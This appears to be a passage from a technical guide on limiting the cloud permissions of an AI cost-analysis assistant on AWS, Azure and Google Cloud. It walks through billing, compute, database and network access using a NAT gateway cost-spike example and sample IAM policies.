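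Google's Viewer role is more like AWS's ReadOnlyAccess policy. It lets a project's viewers read logs and, normally, the files in new storage buckets. Logs may contain customer data, so even the default access of Gemini Cloud Assist's background identity can expose that data.

A tool can take a broad inventory of cloud resources without opening files. AccuKnox's *AWS IAM Permissions Reference* lists 403 permissions that the security vendor's scanner uses to check how a customer's resources are set up. The vendor claims that the scanner never reads the contents of stored objects, but a customer would still have to check the list for calls that return secrets in settings.

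### Charges for reading

Some reads cost money, so an assistant with read-only access can still add to the cloud bill. AWS charges $0.01 for each request to the Cost Explorer API. CloudWatch log queries cost $0.005 per gigabyte scanned in Northern Virginia, whether or not they find anything.

Suppose the company generates 200 GB of flow logs a day. Searching thirty days of them scans 6,000 GB and costs $30. An assistant that runs ten slightly different searches, one for each hypothesis, spends $300. Fifty Cost Explorer requests would cost 50 cents. A careful investigator would first find the day the charge rose and search only that day's logs, for $1.

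AWS has no policy condition that limits how much data a log query scans, but the assistant's software can impose a maximum time range. Restricting the role to one log group also prevents charges for scanning the others.

ReadOnlyAccess also allows some paid actions that few people would think of as reading, such as `polly:SynthesizeSpeech`, which turns text into spoken audio at a price per character. Other actions it allows can disturb running systems. When a program receives a message from SQS, AWS's message queue service, the queue hides that message from other programs for 30 seconds by default. An assistant that uses `sqs:Receive*` to look at a queue of customer orders could therefore delay those orders.

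### A map of the company's systems

An intruder can learn a good deal from configuration data alone. FinOps Agent's role can list the organisation's accounts, the machines and functions in its own account, the databases with their network addresses, and recent changes with the names of the people who made them. Each of these facts can help explain a charge, but an intruder could combine them to work out which database is probably the important one, which engineer can change it, and at what hours nobody is likely to be watching.

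DevOps Agent draws such a map to show how an application's parts connect. AWS notes that the map may include resources that the agent's role can't inspect, because the agent can find them through Resource Explorer, an AWS search service with its own permissions. Narrowing the role therefore won't necessarily remove a resource from the map.

Leaking a map of a company's infrastructure is less serious than leaking passwords or customer records, and an assistant needs most of the information in that map to trace costs. Companies that worry about this exposure should give the assistant access to fewer accounts and restrict who can read its reports. Blocking individual describe calls does little, because the remaining ones reveal much of the same structure.

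Reports can also spread the contents of logs. AWS warns that DevOps Agent "does not filter PII information when summarizing data" from investigations, recommendations or chats. PII is personally identifiable information, such as names and email addresses. If a log line contains a customer's address, the agent may copy it into a summary and post it to Slack, where people without access to the log can read it.

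AWS recommends removing personal data before it enters the logs, and makes this the customer's responsibility. Doing so protects the data from every reader, human or AI. But developers have to anticipate everything their software might write, and it doesn't remove data from lines already stored. Until a company has cleaned up its logs, limiting which ones the assistant can search is more dependable.

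### A rule for granting reads

A workable rule is to grant configuration reads broadly and limit content reads to named resources. Letting the assistant see every route table, for instance, exposes little, and many configuration reads can't be restricted to particular resources. One of AWS's sample policies is meant to let DevOps Agent describe only the machines tagged as production, but EC2 doesn't support that condition for `ec2:DescribeInstances`, so the policy would probably block the call altogether.

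The rule only works if administrators classify a call by what it can return. `lambda:ListFunctions` and `ec2:DescribeInstanceAttribute` belong with the content reads wherever people keep passwords in the settings they return, even though both look like configuration reads. AWS can't restrict `lambda:ListFunctions` to named functions, so administrators can either leave it out or move the passwords to Secrets Manager before granting it. Without it, the assistant may not be able to find oversized functions, which for many companies is a good reason to move the passwords.

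For the NAT gateway question, the assistant would have access to Cost Explorer, CloudWatch metrics, the list of recent changes, and the calls that describe gateways, endpoints and route tables. It could search the flow logs but no other log group, and it couldn't read files, parameters or start-up scripts. If the flow logs pointed to the machine that runs the nightly export, the assistant could ask for that job's log group, and an administrator could add that group by name to the assistant's permissions.

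## Access to billing and cost data

Every cost investigation starts with the bill, so a cost assistant needs some access to it. Besides totals, a cloud bill lists the company's accounts and the services each one uses, and the detailed version lists individual machines and storage buckets. The bill also contains tags, which are labels that engineers attach to resources so that the finance department can assign charges to projects. A tag such as `project: store-closures` reveals a plan even if the reader never sees a cost figure.

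Two Cost Explorer calls make such names easy to collect. `ce:GetTags` returns the tags in use, and `ce:GetDimensionValues` returns the values a caller can filter by, such as accounts and regions. An assistant has an ordinary reason to make these calls, since it needs a project's exact name to look up the project's cost.

Costs can also reveal the discounts that a large customer has negotiated. AWS publishes its list prices, so an assistant, or anyone else who can see both the cost and the usage, can calculate the discount without seeing the contract. In the NAT gateway example, 2,000 GB costs $90 at the list price. If the bill showed $81, the company would have a 10% discount.

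### Billing actions and the questions they answer

AWS spreads its cost data over several services, each with its own actions. Some of these actions concern commitments, which AWS sells as Savings Plans and reservations. The customer promises to spend a certain amount or use certain machines for one or three years in return for lower prices.

| Service | Question it answers | Example action |
|---|---|---|
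| Cost Explorer: costs | What did we spend, and on what? | `ce:GetCostAndUsage` |
| Cost Explorer: comparisons | What drove the change between two months? | `ce:GetCostComparisonDrivers` |
| Cost Explorer: commitments | Are we using the discounts we paid for? | `ce:GetSavingsPlansUtilization` |
| Cost Anomaly Detection | Which charges rose unexpectedly? | `ce:GetAnomalies` |
| Cost Optimization Hub | Where could we save money, and how much? | `cost-optimization-hub:ListRecommendations` |
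| Compute Optimizer | Which machines are idle or too large? | `compute-optimizer:GetEC2InstanceRecommendations` |
| Budgets | Are we spending more than we planned? | `budgets:ViewBudget` |
| Price List | What does AWS charge for this? | `pricing:GetProducts` |
| Data Exports | What does each line of the bill contain? | `s3:GetObject` on the export's files |

An assistant that explains cost spikes needs Cost Explorer's cost calls and perhaps the anomaly calls. The two optimisation services help it find waste, a separate job that a company can leave out at first. Access to price lists is safe to grant because, as AWS notes, they contain no customer-specific data.

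Even with the right permissions, an assistant may get no data from a service until someone sets it up. AWS says customers must opt in to Compute Optimizer and create at least one anomaly monitor before FinOps Agent can use them. An administrator who gets an empty answer should check that the service is set up before adding permissions.

Detailed exports need separate access controls because Cost Explorer permissions don't apply to them. AWS writes the exports as files to an S3 bucket, and an assistant that can open a file can see every account and column in it. In April 2026, AWS began to deliver exports directly to a bucket in another account, if both accounts authorise it (AWS, 2026). The person who creates an export can choose which accounts and data it includes, so giving the assistant its own small export is safer than giving it access to the finance department's full one.

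### Costs by service and by resource

`ce:GetCostAndUsage` returns cost and usage totals, for instance by service, account or usage type. `ce:GetCostAndUsageWithResources` can also break them down by resource. In the NAT gateway example, the first call shows that an account's gateway charges rose by $85.50 a day, and the second shows which of the account's gateways was responsible.

AWS identifies some resources, such as buckets and functions, by names that people chose, so a list of storage charges might reveal a bucket called `merger-documents`. Cost Explorer keeps resource-level costs for only 14 days, so an investigation that starts three weeks after a cost spike needs a detailed export or another source.

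AWS suggests removing `ce:GetCostAndUsageWithResources`, or denying it explicitly, if users shouldn't see costs by resource. Recommendations from Cost Optimization Hub and Compute Optimizer still identify resources, so a company that wants to hide resource names has to withhold those recommendations too. The assistant can answer the NAT gateway question without resource-level costs, because CloudWatch metrics show which gateway carried the traffic.

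### Permissions a cost assistant should not hold

An assistant that explains charges doesn't need to see how the company pays them, and it shouldn't be able to create new ones. Administrators should leave out the following:

- **Payment details and tax records.** `payments:GetPaymentInstrument` returns information about a payment method, and `tax:GetTaxRegistrationDocument` retrieves a tax document.
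- **Contracts, invoices and purchase orders.** According to AWS, `billing:GetContractInformation` returns the contract number, the names of end-user organisations and whether the account serves public-sector customers.
- **Changes to billing preferences.** `billing:UpdateBillingPreferences` controls how accounts share credits and discounts. A change could raise one team's bill and lower another's although neither has changed its usage.
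- **Purchases of commitments.** These include `savingsplans:CreateSavingsPlan` and `ec2:PurchaseReservedInstancesOffering`. A three-year Savings Plan at $10 an hour costs about $263,000, and AWS generally doesn't let customers cancel.

Some action names can wrongly suggest a purchase. `ce:GetSavingsPlansPurchaseRecommendation` only retrieves recommendations, and `ce:StartCommitmentPurchaseAnalysis` only requests an analysis, although AWS classes the latter as a write action.

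Wildcard permissions are riskier. `ce:*` lets the assistant delete anomaly monitors as well as read cost reports, and without those monitors the company would get no alert about the next spike. `budgets:*` is worse because AWS Budgets can act when spending passes a threshold. AWS publishes a policy for these actions that lets Budgets stop machines and databases. An assistant with full Budgets access and permission to pass the service a suitable role could set up a rule that shuts down production.

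### Three AWS policies compared

AWS publishes three policies that an administrator might use as a starting point: the Amazon Q cost policy, the sample policy for FinOps Agent's agent role, and AWSBillingReadOnlyAccess, a managed policy for people who view bills in the console.

| Does the policy include... | Amazon Q cost policy | FinOps Agent sample | AWSBillingReadOnlyAccess |
|---|---|---|---|
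| Costs by service | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Costs by resource in Cost Explorer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Forecasts and anomalies | Yes | Yes | No |
| Savings recommendations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Budgets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Infrastructure, change records and log searches | No | Yes | No |
| Invoices, contracts, payment methods and tax | No | No | Yes |

Despite its name, AWSBillingReadOnlyAccess is the worst fit for a cost assistant and better suits accounts staff. The version AWS last edited on 8 April 2026 has 14 actions for payments, 11 for invoicing, five for purchase orders and three for tax, but none for anomalies, forecasts or savings recommendations. AWS added nine of the payment actions in November 2024, mostly for loan-like financing arrangements, and every role with the policy received them automatically.

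The FinOps Agent sample policy grants almost all the permissions in the Amazon Q policy, plus read access to infrastructure and permission to search logs. The managed version also grants access to invoices and discounts, so a company that doesn't want the agent to see those should base its own policy on the sample.

The Amazon Q policy is the best starting point of the three for a company building its own assistant. It has 38 actions, all for reading costs, prices, recommendations and free-tier status, plus seven permissions for using Q, including `q:PassRequest`. An administrator can remove the Q permissions and any others the assistant's job doesn't require.

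### Why the policies apply to every resource

All three policies use `"Resource": "*"` for their cost actions. AWS gives administrators the rule that "Resource is always * for AWS Billing". The more detailed reference from AWS shows that this is only partly true for Cost Explorer:

| Cost Explorer action | What can replace `*` |
|---|---|
| Costs, forecasts, comparisons and tags | A billing view |
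| Anomalies | An anomaly monitor |
| Reservations and Savings Plans | Nothing |

A billing view is a set of cost data that AWS treats as a resource with its own ARN. AWS's *Controlling cost management data access with Billing View* explains that every account has a primary view containing its own charges. The primary view of the management account, which heads the organisation and receives its consolidated bill, contains the charges of every account in the organisation.

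The same policy can expose very different amounts of data depending on which account contains the role. A role with `ce:GetCostAndUsage` on `*` can read only that account's costs in an ordinary member account, but the whole organisation's costs in the management account. An administrator can therefore first narrow the permission by choosing where to create the role.

### Cost-visibility preferences and billing groups

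The management account can also limit what member accounts see. AWS's *Controlling access to Cost Explorer* lists separate preferences for access to Cost Explorer, for refunds and credits, and for discounts. These apply to both Amazon Q and the console, so turning off the discounts preference hides discounts in both.

The preferences apply to all member accounts. AWS says that a management account can't grant Cost Explorer access to individual member accounts. An administrator who hides discounts from one assistant therefore also hides them from every other team.

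Another way to hide discounts is a service called AWS Billing Conductor, which puts accounts into billing groups and shows them rates chosen by the company instead of those it really pays. AWS calls these pro forma rates. An assistant in such an account would normally see only the pro forma figures, but there are several ways around this:

- Reservation recommendations don't support pro forma rates, and AWS says that unsupported features show the real ones.
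- A custom billing view shared with the account contains data from the standard AWS bill, according to AWS's *Sharing custom billing views*.
- Since 15 June 2026, accounts in billing groups have kept their historical costs at the original rates, as AWS (2026) announced. A question about how this year compares with last year could therefore reveal the discount.

Billing groups are useful for charging internal customers, but a company that uses them to hide its real rates should also deny the actions that return those rates.

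### What custom billing views can restrict

The management account can create a custom billing view, which shows only part of the organisation's costs, filtered by account or tag, and share it with the account that needs it. A role in that account can then read those costs without access to the management account. Since September 2025, companies have also been able to share views with accounts outside their organisation, according to AWS's *Billing View now supports cost management data from multiple organizations* (2025).

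Views don't work with every billing tool. AWS's *Accessing cost management data using billing views*, a guide for its China regions, gives the following limits:

| Works with a custom view | Doesn't work with a custom view |
|---|---|
| Cost and usage reports in Cost Explorer | Reservation reports in Cost Explorer |
| Forecasts | Savings opportunities and cost monitors on the billing home page |
| Budgets | Data Exports |

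A view filtered by tag leaves out untagged resources, which may well include a NAT gateway shared by several projects. If the gateway's costs rose, the assistant would report that nothing unusual had happened. Filtering by account avoids this problem.

The assistant's software must also name the view in its requests, because Cost Explorer otherwise uses the account's primary view. Administrators should check that the software can do this before relying on a custom view. They should also not grant the assistant `billing:CreateBillingView` or `billing:PutResourcePolicy`, since it might use them to share cost data with an outside account.

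### Management account or member account

A company might place the assistant in the management account because the whole organisation's cost data is there, but a mistake in the assistant's policy could do more damage in that account than in any other. The management account can create and close other accounts, and the organisation-wide limits that restrict roles elsewhere don't apply to roles inside it.

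AWS's *Introducing custom billing views* recommends another arrangement, in which a company creates a separate member account for FinOps work and shares an unfiltered view of the organisation's costs with it. A role in that account can use Cost Explorer for the whole organisation but has no access to the management account. This arrangement also suits an assistant, and the company can filter the view if the assistant's job covers only some of the accounts.

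The member account has less billing data. Reservation and Savings Plans reports don't work with a custom view, and anomaly monitors for the whole organisation stay in the management account, so an agent in another account may not start its investigations automatically. Savings recommendations are less of a problem, because a company can make a member account the administrator for Cost Optimization Hub. AWS's *Document history* dates this option to August 2024. A detailed export delivered to the FinOps account can supply much of the missing information about commitments.

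From the management account, the assistant would see the NAT gateway charge but couldn't find its cause. `cloudtrail:LookupEvents` would return the management account's own change records, but the engineer deleted the endpoint in another account. The assistant would still need separate access to that account.

If a team only asks about its own bill, the simplest place for the assistant is the team's own account. The account's primary view already contains the team's costs, and a role there can also look up the team's network settings. A large company would need many such assistants, so it may prefer a single one in a FinOps account for questions that span teams. The management account makes sense mainly for an assistant that has to analyse commitments across the whole organisation, and even that assistant needs only the billing actions.

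### Azure and Google Cloud

Azure's closest equivalent to these policies is the Cost Management Reader role, which lets its holder see costs, budgets and savings advice. An administrator can assign it on a management group (a collection of subscriptions), a subscription or a resource group. An assistant given the role only on one application's resource group sees only that application's costs.

The role gives access to costs by resource as well as by service, so the assistant can break the figures down to individual machines. It also lets the holder open support tickets, despite the word "Reader" in its name. A company that wants strictly read-only access can create a custom role without that permission.

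Azure has separate billing scopes for invoices and contracts, such as billing accounts, billing profiles and invoice sections. Someone with a reader role at these scopes can see invoices and negotiated prices, which a cost assistant rarely needs. Companies with an Enterprise Agreement, Microsoft's contract for large customers, can stop people with subscription access from seeing charges, similar to how AWS's preferences work for member accounts.

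On Google Cloud, an administrator can grant the Billing Account Viewer role on a billing account, which pays for one or more projects. An assistant with this role can see the costs of all those projects, along with prices and transactions. An assistant that serves one team can instead have the permission `billing.resourceCosts.get` on the team's project, which covers only that project's costs.

Answering detailed questions often requires Google's billing export, which is stored in BigQuery, Google's analytics database. The administrator can let the assistant read only the dataset that holds the export. BigQuery can also restrict rows, so that the assistant sees charges only for certain projects. But once a table has a row rule, anyone not covered by one sees no rows, so the finance department needs its own rule or its reports will be empty. Alternatively, the administrator can give the assistant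 a filtered view of the table without changing the table itself.

Azure exports cost data as files in a storage account, where an administrator can limit the assistant to one container (similar to a folder). Azure can't filter the rows inside a file, so a company that wants to restrict the data should create a separate export for each subscription or resource group.

### A policy for the first step of the NAT gateway example

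The first step is to find out which charge rose, in which account and from which day. Suppose the company has placed its assistant in a FinOps account, and its management account, `111122223333`, has shared a custom view covering the four accounts that the assistant serves. The assistant could start with this policy:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "ReadCostsOfFourAccounts",
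      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": [
        "ce:GetCostAndUsage",
        "ce:GetDimensionValues",
        "billing:GetBillingViewData"
      ],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:billing::111122223333:billingview/custom-EXAMPLE"
    }
  ]
}
```

`Version` specifies the version of AWS's policy language, and `Sid` is a label for people who read the policy. `Effect` has to be "Allow" because AWS denies access by default.

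The assistant relies mainly on `ce:GetCostAndUsage`. It uses this permission to find the rise under "EC2-Other" and then break that heading down by account and usage type until it reaches a charge with `NatGateway-Bytes` in its name.

`ce:GetDimensionValues` supplies the exact names to filter by. Without it, the model might guess a name that doesn't exist, get no costs back and conclude that there was no charge.

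The policy includes `billing:GetBillingViewData` because AWS describes it as the permission to get cost and usage data for a particular view. Cost Explorer may not require it in every setup, so the administrator should test the policy without it and remove it if the calls still work.

The `Resource` line limits all three actions to the shared view, whose real identifier replaces `custom-EXAMPLE`. If the assistant doesn't specify a view, Cost Explorer uses the FinOps account's own primary view. The policy doesn't cover that view, so AWS should refuse the request, but this is also worth testing.

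The policy leaves out costs by resource, forecasts and recommendations because this step doesn't use them. It also leaves out `ce:GetTags`, but this does little to hide project names. `ce:GetCostAndUsage` can group charges by a tag if the caller knows the tag's name, and "project" is easy to guess.

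## Access to compute, database and network services

With the billing policy alone, the assistant can trace a cost increase to one line of the bill, but no further. For example, Cost Explorer shows that the `NatGateway-Bytes` charge in account `444455556666` started rising on a Tuesday. The assistant can divide the cost by the usage to see that the price per gigabyte hasn't changed.

A billing-only assistant must stop here, because no billing service records which machine sent the traffic or why it went through the gateway.

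The missing facts are in compute, database and network services. Ideally the assistant would have access only to the machine, database and gateway involved. AWS allows such narrow grants for only some actions.

### Checking what a policy can restrict

AWS documents every action in its Service Authorization Reference. Each entry lists the resource types and condition keys that a policy can use to control the action. AWS's *Can I do that with policy?* explains how to read these entries. When a request arrives, the service collects a fixed set of information about it, and a policy can test only that information. For example, a policy can check an uploaded file's encryption method, but not its contents or size. If the reference doesn't list a service-specific condition key for an action, administrators can't use that key to control the action.

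AWS also publishes the reference as JSON files, so a company can write a script that looks for conditions its policies can't use.

### Compute: inventory, metrics and scaling

Most questions about compute costs concern machines that are too large, idle or too numerous. Many companies use Auto Scaling, an AWS service that starts and stops a group of machines as demand changes, so the assistant may also need to read the group's settings.

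| Question | Action | What it returns | Can a policy name the resource? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which machines do we have? | `ec2:DescribeInstances` | Sizes, states, launch times, network addresses and tags | No, only the region |
| Which disks are we paying for? | `ec2:DescribeVolumes` | Sizes, types and the machines they belong to | No, only the region |
| How busy is a machine? | `cloudwatch:GetMetricData` | Measurements over time, such as processor use | No |
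| How many machines can a group start? | `autoscaling:DescribeAutoScalingGroups` | Minimum, maximum and current numbers | No |
| Why did the group grow last night? | `autoscaling:DescribeScalingActivities` | The time and cause of each change | No |
| How is one machine set up? | `ec2:DescribeInstanceAttribute` | One setting at a time, including the start-up script | Yes, by ID or tag |

To find an oversized machine, the assistant compares the machine's size in the inventory with its processor use in CloudWatch. It should be careful with the result, because EC2 doesn't report memory use by default, and a machine that uses 5% of its processor may still need all of its memory.

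AWS's *Amazon CloudWatch permissions reference* tells administrators to use an asterisk as the resource for CloudWatch actions. An assistant that can check one machine's CPU usage can therefore read every metric in the account. Most of these metrics are harmless, but some companies publish business figures to CloudWatch, such as orders per minute.

`ec2:DescribeInstanceAttribute` is the only call in the table that AWS can limit to a single machine, and a cost assistant rarely needs it. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon EC2* lists no condition key for the setting that the caller requests, so an administrator who lets the assistant look up a machine's size this way also lets it read the start-up script. `ec2:DescribeLaunchTemplateVersions` can expose the same script, because it returns the templates that Auto Scaling uses to start machines. AWS can limit that call only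 by region, so it is safer to leave it out. `ec2:DescribeInstances` already gives the sizes of the machines that an Auto Scaling group has started.

### An AWS example that limits machines by tag

A company may want the assistant to see its production machines but not those that belong to an unannounced project. In a copy from December 2025, AWS's guide to limiting DevOps Agent offers a policy for this. It allows `ec2:DescribeInstances` and `ec2:DescribeInstanceStatus` on every resource, with this condition:

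```json
"Condition": {
  "StringEquals": {"aws:ResourceTag/Environment": "production"}
}
```

According to the guide, this limits the agent to machines tagged `Environment=production`. But an August 2026 copy of the EC2 reference lists only `ec2:Region` for both actions and no tag key. The call asks for a list of machines, so AWS has no single machine whose tag it could check when deciding whether to allow the request.

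A request to list machines has no value for `aws:ResourceTag/Environment`. `StringEquals` is false when the key is missing, so the policy statement with that condition doesn't apply. If no other statement allows the call, AWS refuses it, and the assistant can't list any machines, including the production ones.

This mistake is at least safe and easy to notice. An attempt to fix it can do more harm:

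- If the administrator changes `StringEquals` to `StringEqualsIfExists`, the condition passes whenever the key is missing. The call now works but returns every machine, although the policy still appears to restrict the assistant to production.
- If the administrator allows the call everywhere and adds a denial for machines whose tag does not equal "production", AWS treats the missing tag as unequal. The denial then blocks every call.

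The assistant's software can include a tag filter in its request so EC2 returns only the production machines. This keeps other machines out of ordinary answers, but the policy can't require the filter, so another tool that uses the same role could leave it out.

Tags can restrict many actions that change a machine. A sample policy in AWS's *How do I restrict access of IAM Identities to specific Amazon EC2* lets a user start, stop or reboot only machines tagged `Owner=Bob`. The same policy allows `ec2:Describe*` on every resource, so the user can see every machine, including those they can't restart.

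Another example in the DevOps Agent guide limits the agent to two regions, using a condition that AWS supports. This condition is worth adding to most policies, but it doesn't separate teams that work in the same region.

### Accounts, subscriptions and projects as the boundary

Tags can't limit the inventory, so the practical boundary on AWS is the account. EC2's describe calls return only resources in the account that contains the role, with a few exceptions such as subnets shared by another account. An assistant using a role in the production account therefore can't list anything in the unannounced project's account, even if the role's policy contains an asterisk. The company only has to avoid creating a role for the assistant in the project's account.

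DevOps Agent follows this pattern, with one role in the account where the customer creates the agent and a separate role in each additional account the customer connects. A company that builds its own assistant can do the same. In the NAT gateway example, the assistant has its main role in the FinOps account. Each of the four accounts it serves would have a small investigation role whose trust policy names that main role. The assistant's software would then assume only the role for account `444455556666`, because the bill has already shown that the charge is there.

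A company that runs everything in one account can't do this without moving systems, which may take months. As a stopgap, it could run a scheduled job that writes a list of production machines to a file and give the assistant access to that file instead of `ec2:DescribeInstances`. The list would be slightly out of date, but that rarely matters for questions about costs.

Boundaries can also hinder an investigation. Large companies often send outgoing traffic from many accounts through NAT gateways in one central network account. The charge then appears in the network account, while the machine that caused it is in another. An assistant with a role in only one of these accounts can find the charge or the machine, but not both. AWS similarly warns that DevOps Agent may miss causes in supporting infrastructure if its access is too narrow.

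Azure and Google Cloud offer smaller boundaries. An Azure administrator can assign the Reader role on a subscription, a resource group or a single machine, and can therefore separate access to two applications in the same subscription. The usual boundary on Google Cloud is the project, which often contains only one application.

### Databases: sizing and idle checks

RDS, AWS's managed database service, gives administrators more control over access than EC2 does. According to the AWS reference, administrators can write a policy that applies only to a particular database for most of the calls a cost assistant might use.

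| Question | Action | What it returns | Can a policy name the database? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large is the database server? | `rds:DescribeDBInstances` | Server size, storage, software, network address and backup settings | Yes, by name or tag |
| Is anyone using it? | `cloudwatch:GetMetricData` | Connections, processor use and free storage | No |
| What is slowing it down? | `pi:GetResourceMetrics` | Database load over time, broken down by cause | Yes |
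| Which old backups are we paying for? | `rds:DescribeDBSnapshots` | Dates, sizes and source databases | Yes, by name or tag |
| What did the database write to its log? | `rds:DownloadDBLogFilePortion` | Up to 1 MB of a log file | Yes, by name or tag |

If a policy allows access to only one database, the assistant must name that database in its request. A request without a name covers every database, so AWS is likely to refuse it. The assistant must therefore get the name from somewhere else, such as a tag on the machine that uses the database.

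An assistant can size a database and check whether it is idle without reading its tables. To size it, the assistant compares the server's size with several weeks of processor, memory and connection metrics. If the server has 16 processors and has never used more than 8% of their capacity, it is probably too large. A database with no connections for a month is a good candidate for deletion, although it may serve a report that runs once a quarter. The assistant should ask the database's owner about this, because the rows wouldn't show whether such a report exists.

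Settings and metrics are also enough for the NAT gateway example. Suppose `rds:DescribeDBInstances` shows that the exported database has 2,400 GB of storage, and the `FreeStorageSpace` metric shows 500 GB free. The database then holds about 1,900 GB, which matches the extra traffic each night. A compressed copy would be smaller, so the match supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

### From database settings to customer data

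Ordered by how much they can reveal, the ways of reading a database are roughly these:

1. Descriptions of the database server give its size and network address.
2. Performance metrics show how busy the database is and at what hours.
3. Captured query text shows what programs asked the database, sometimes including customers' names.
4. Snapshots are complete copies of the database at one moment, although a description of a snapshot contains no rows.
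5. Table reads return current customer data directly.

Most cost questions need only server descriptions and metrics. An administrator who wants to include more should know which calls return it.

#### Captured queries

Performance Insights is an RDS feature that records which queries put load on a database. It can break that load down by dimensions, such as the application or the query. AWS's *Granting fine-grained access for Database Insights* now documents the feature's access controls for Aurora databases under the name Database Insights.

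Two of these dimensions contain query text. `db.sql_tokenized.statement` replaces the values in a query with placeholders but still shows the names of tables and columns, so it might return `SELECT * FROM patients WHERE surname = ?`. `db.sql.statement` keeps the values and would include the patient's surname.

`pi:GetResourceMetrics` can return the first 500 bytes of a query, which is enough to include a name and an email address, according to the documentation for AWS's code library. `pi:GetDimensionKeyDetails` retrieves the query's full text, according to a copy of AWS's code published by NetApp.

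The `pi:Dimensions` condition key lets administrators control which of these details the assistant can see. But one of the sample policies in AWS's *Granting fine-grained access for Performance Insights* is a poor template for protecting customer data. It allows all dimensions for `pi:GetResourceMetrics` and `pi:DescribeDimensionKeys`, then denies the tokenised text only for `pi:GetResourceMetrics`. AWS's sample response shows that `pi:DescribeDimensionKeys` still returns that text. The policy also doesn't deny `db.sql.statement`, so both calls can still return queries containing customers' values. AWS wrote the sample to show how the key works, and a company that needs to hide query text should write its own policy.

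It is safer to list the dimensions that the assistant may use:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "pi:GetResourceMetrics",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:pi:us-east-1:444455556666:metrics/rds/db-EXAMPLE",
  "Condition": {
    "ForAllValues:StringEquals": {
      "pi:Dimensions": ["db.wait_event.name", "db.sql_tokenized.id"]
    }
  }
}
```

The first dimension shows what the database was waiting for, such as a slow disk. The second gives each query an identifier without its text, so the assistant can report that one query causes most of the load and an engineer can look it up. `ForAllValues` is also true when a request contains no dimensions, which lets the assistant read the total load. The administrator can check the result by calling `pi:ListAvailableResourceDimensions` under the assistant's role, if the role permits it. The call's `AuthorizedActions` parameter limits the list to dimensions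 the role can use.

Query text can also reach the assistant through logs. Databases can write slow queries to a log file, which RDS can copy to CloudWatch. The documented policy for FinOps Agent has no Performance Insights actions, but it lets the agent's role search every log group. The role can identify a database's log group because RDS includes the database's name in the group's name, and the role can get database names from `rds:DescribeDBInstances`. A company that sends slow-query logs to CloudWatch should assume that this role can read them.

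#### Snapshots and tables

`rds:DescribeDBSnapshots` returns only a snapshot's metadata, such as its date and size. To read the data itself, a caller has to export the snapshot to S3 with `rds:StartExportTask` or create a new database from it. AWS classes these as write actions, so a strictly read-only role can't perform them.

A company that runs its own database on an EC2 machine has less protection from an assistant with read access, because AWS classes `ebs:GetSnapshotBlock`, which returns the raw data in a disk snapshot, as a read. An assistant looking for old disk snapshots needs only `ec2:DescribeSnapshots`, which gives their dates and sizes.

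Two further actions give access to database tables, and a cost assistant needs neither. According to AWS, `rds-db:connect` lets a principal log in as a particular database user, whose permissions inside the database determine what the principal can read or change. `rds-data:ExecuteStatement` runs SQL statements on a database through an AWS API. *AWS Amazon RDS Data API IAM Actions*, from AWS Fundamentals, classes this action as "Read", although SQL can also delete rows. The caller also needs the database's password from Secrets Manager, which gives some protection to a company that grants every action labelled "Read".

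### Networks: gateways, routes and endpoints

Network charges are often harder to explain than the cost of a machine, because the charge appears at a gateway while the cause is elsewhere. Charges for load balancers, which spread incoming requests across several machines, are easier to explain. Load balancers cost money by the hour even when no requests arrive, and an assistant can find unused ones by listing them and reading their metrics.

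| Question | Action | What it returns | Can a policy name the resource? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which NAT gateways do we have? | `ec2:DescribeNatGateways` | Identifiers, addresses and subnets | No, only the region |
| Which way does traffic leave a subnet? | `ec2:DescribeRouteTables` | All routes and the subnets that use them | No, only the region |
| Which private routes to AWS services exist? | `ec2:DescribeVpcEndpoints` | The service each endpoint leads to and its route tables | No, only the region |
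| Which load balancers do we have? | `elasticloadbalancing:DescribeLoadBalancers` | Names, addresses and whether they face the internet | No |
| Do we keep flow logs, and where? | `ec2:DescribeFlowLogs` | Settings and storage location, but no records | No, only the region |
| Which machine sent the traffic? | `logs:StartQuery`, then `logs:GetQueryResults` | Matching flow-log records | Yes, by log group for `logs:StartQuery` |

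A route table shows how deleting the endpoint caused the charge. Before the deletion, one row sent traffic for S3's addresses to the gateway endpoint, and another sent all other outside traffic to the NAT gateway. AWS uses the most specific row that matches. When the engineer deleted the endpoint, the S3 row disappeared, so the backup traffic matched the general row and went through the NAT gateway.

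The documented FinOps Agent policy leaves out `ec2:DescribeRouteTables` and the calls that describe NAT gateways, endpoints and flow-log settings. The agent can still find a busy gateway, because `cloudwatch:ListMetrics` returns the identifier of each gateway that reports metrics.

An administrator could attach a second policy with the missing network actions. This may not help, because the agent also needs a tool that makes the calls. The company can check whether the policy helped by asking the agent about an old network charge whose cause is already known.

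### Flow logs

A shortened flow-log record for the nightly export might look like this:

```text
10.0.3.25  203.0.113.50  49822  443  5000000000  1772505600  1772505660
```

The machine at `10.0.3.25` sent 5 GB to a public address in one minute, at 2:40 on a Tuesday morning. The two short numbers are ports, and port 443 indicates an encrypted web connection. The assistant can check AWS's published list to see whether the public address belongs to S3.

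The connections recorded in flow logs can reveal sensitive information, even though the logs don't contain the data that the machines sent. If a company's server regularly contacts a law firm specialising in mergers, someone reading the logs may infer that a deal is planned. An intruder can also use the volumes and times to learn when large transfers are normal, and so when another might go unnoticed.

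An IP address can't identify a particular S3 bucket, so an intruder who copied the database to a bucket in his own AWS account would produce almost the same records as the nightly export. To tell the two apart, the assistant can check the size of the company's export bucket without opening any files, because S3 reports the size to CloudWatch once a day. If the export job keeps every copy, the bucket should grow by about 1,900 GB a night.

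According to AWS's *CloudWatch Logs permissions reference*, a policy can limit searches to one log group. But a policy can't limit a search to some of the rows in that group, so an assistant that can search a log group covering the whole network can see every machine's connections.

The company can instead create a second flow log that covers only the NAT gateway's network interface and send it to a separate log group. The assistant would then see only the traffic that passes through the gateway, and its searches would cost less because they scan less data. AWS's default log format shows the gateway's address as the destination of traffic that machines send through it. The new log therefore needs a custom format that includes the `pkt-dstaddr` field, which records the final destination.

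### Why a network map is sensitive

A network map shows an intruder how to reach the systems listed in an inventory. For example, someone who has broken into a test server can use the route tables to see whether its network connects to production, an office or a partner company. Security groups, AWS's firewall rules for individual machines, show which connections those machines accept. With both, the intruder can plan a route to the database without running a network scan that security tools might detect.

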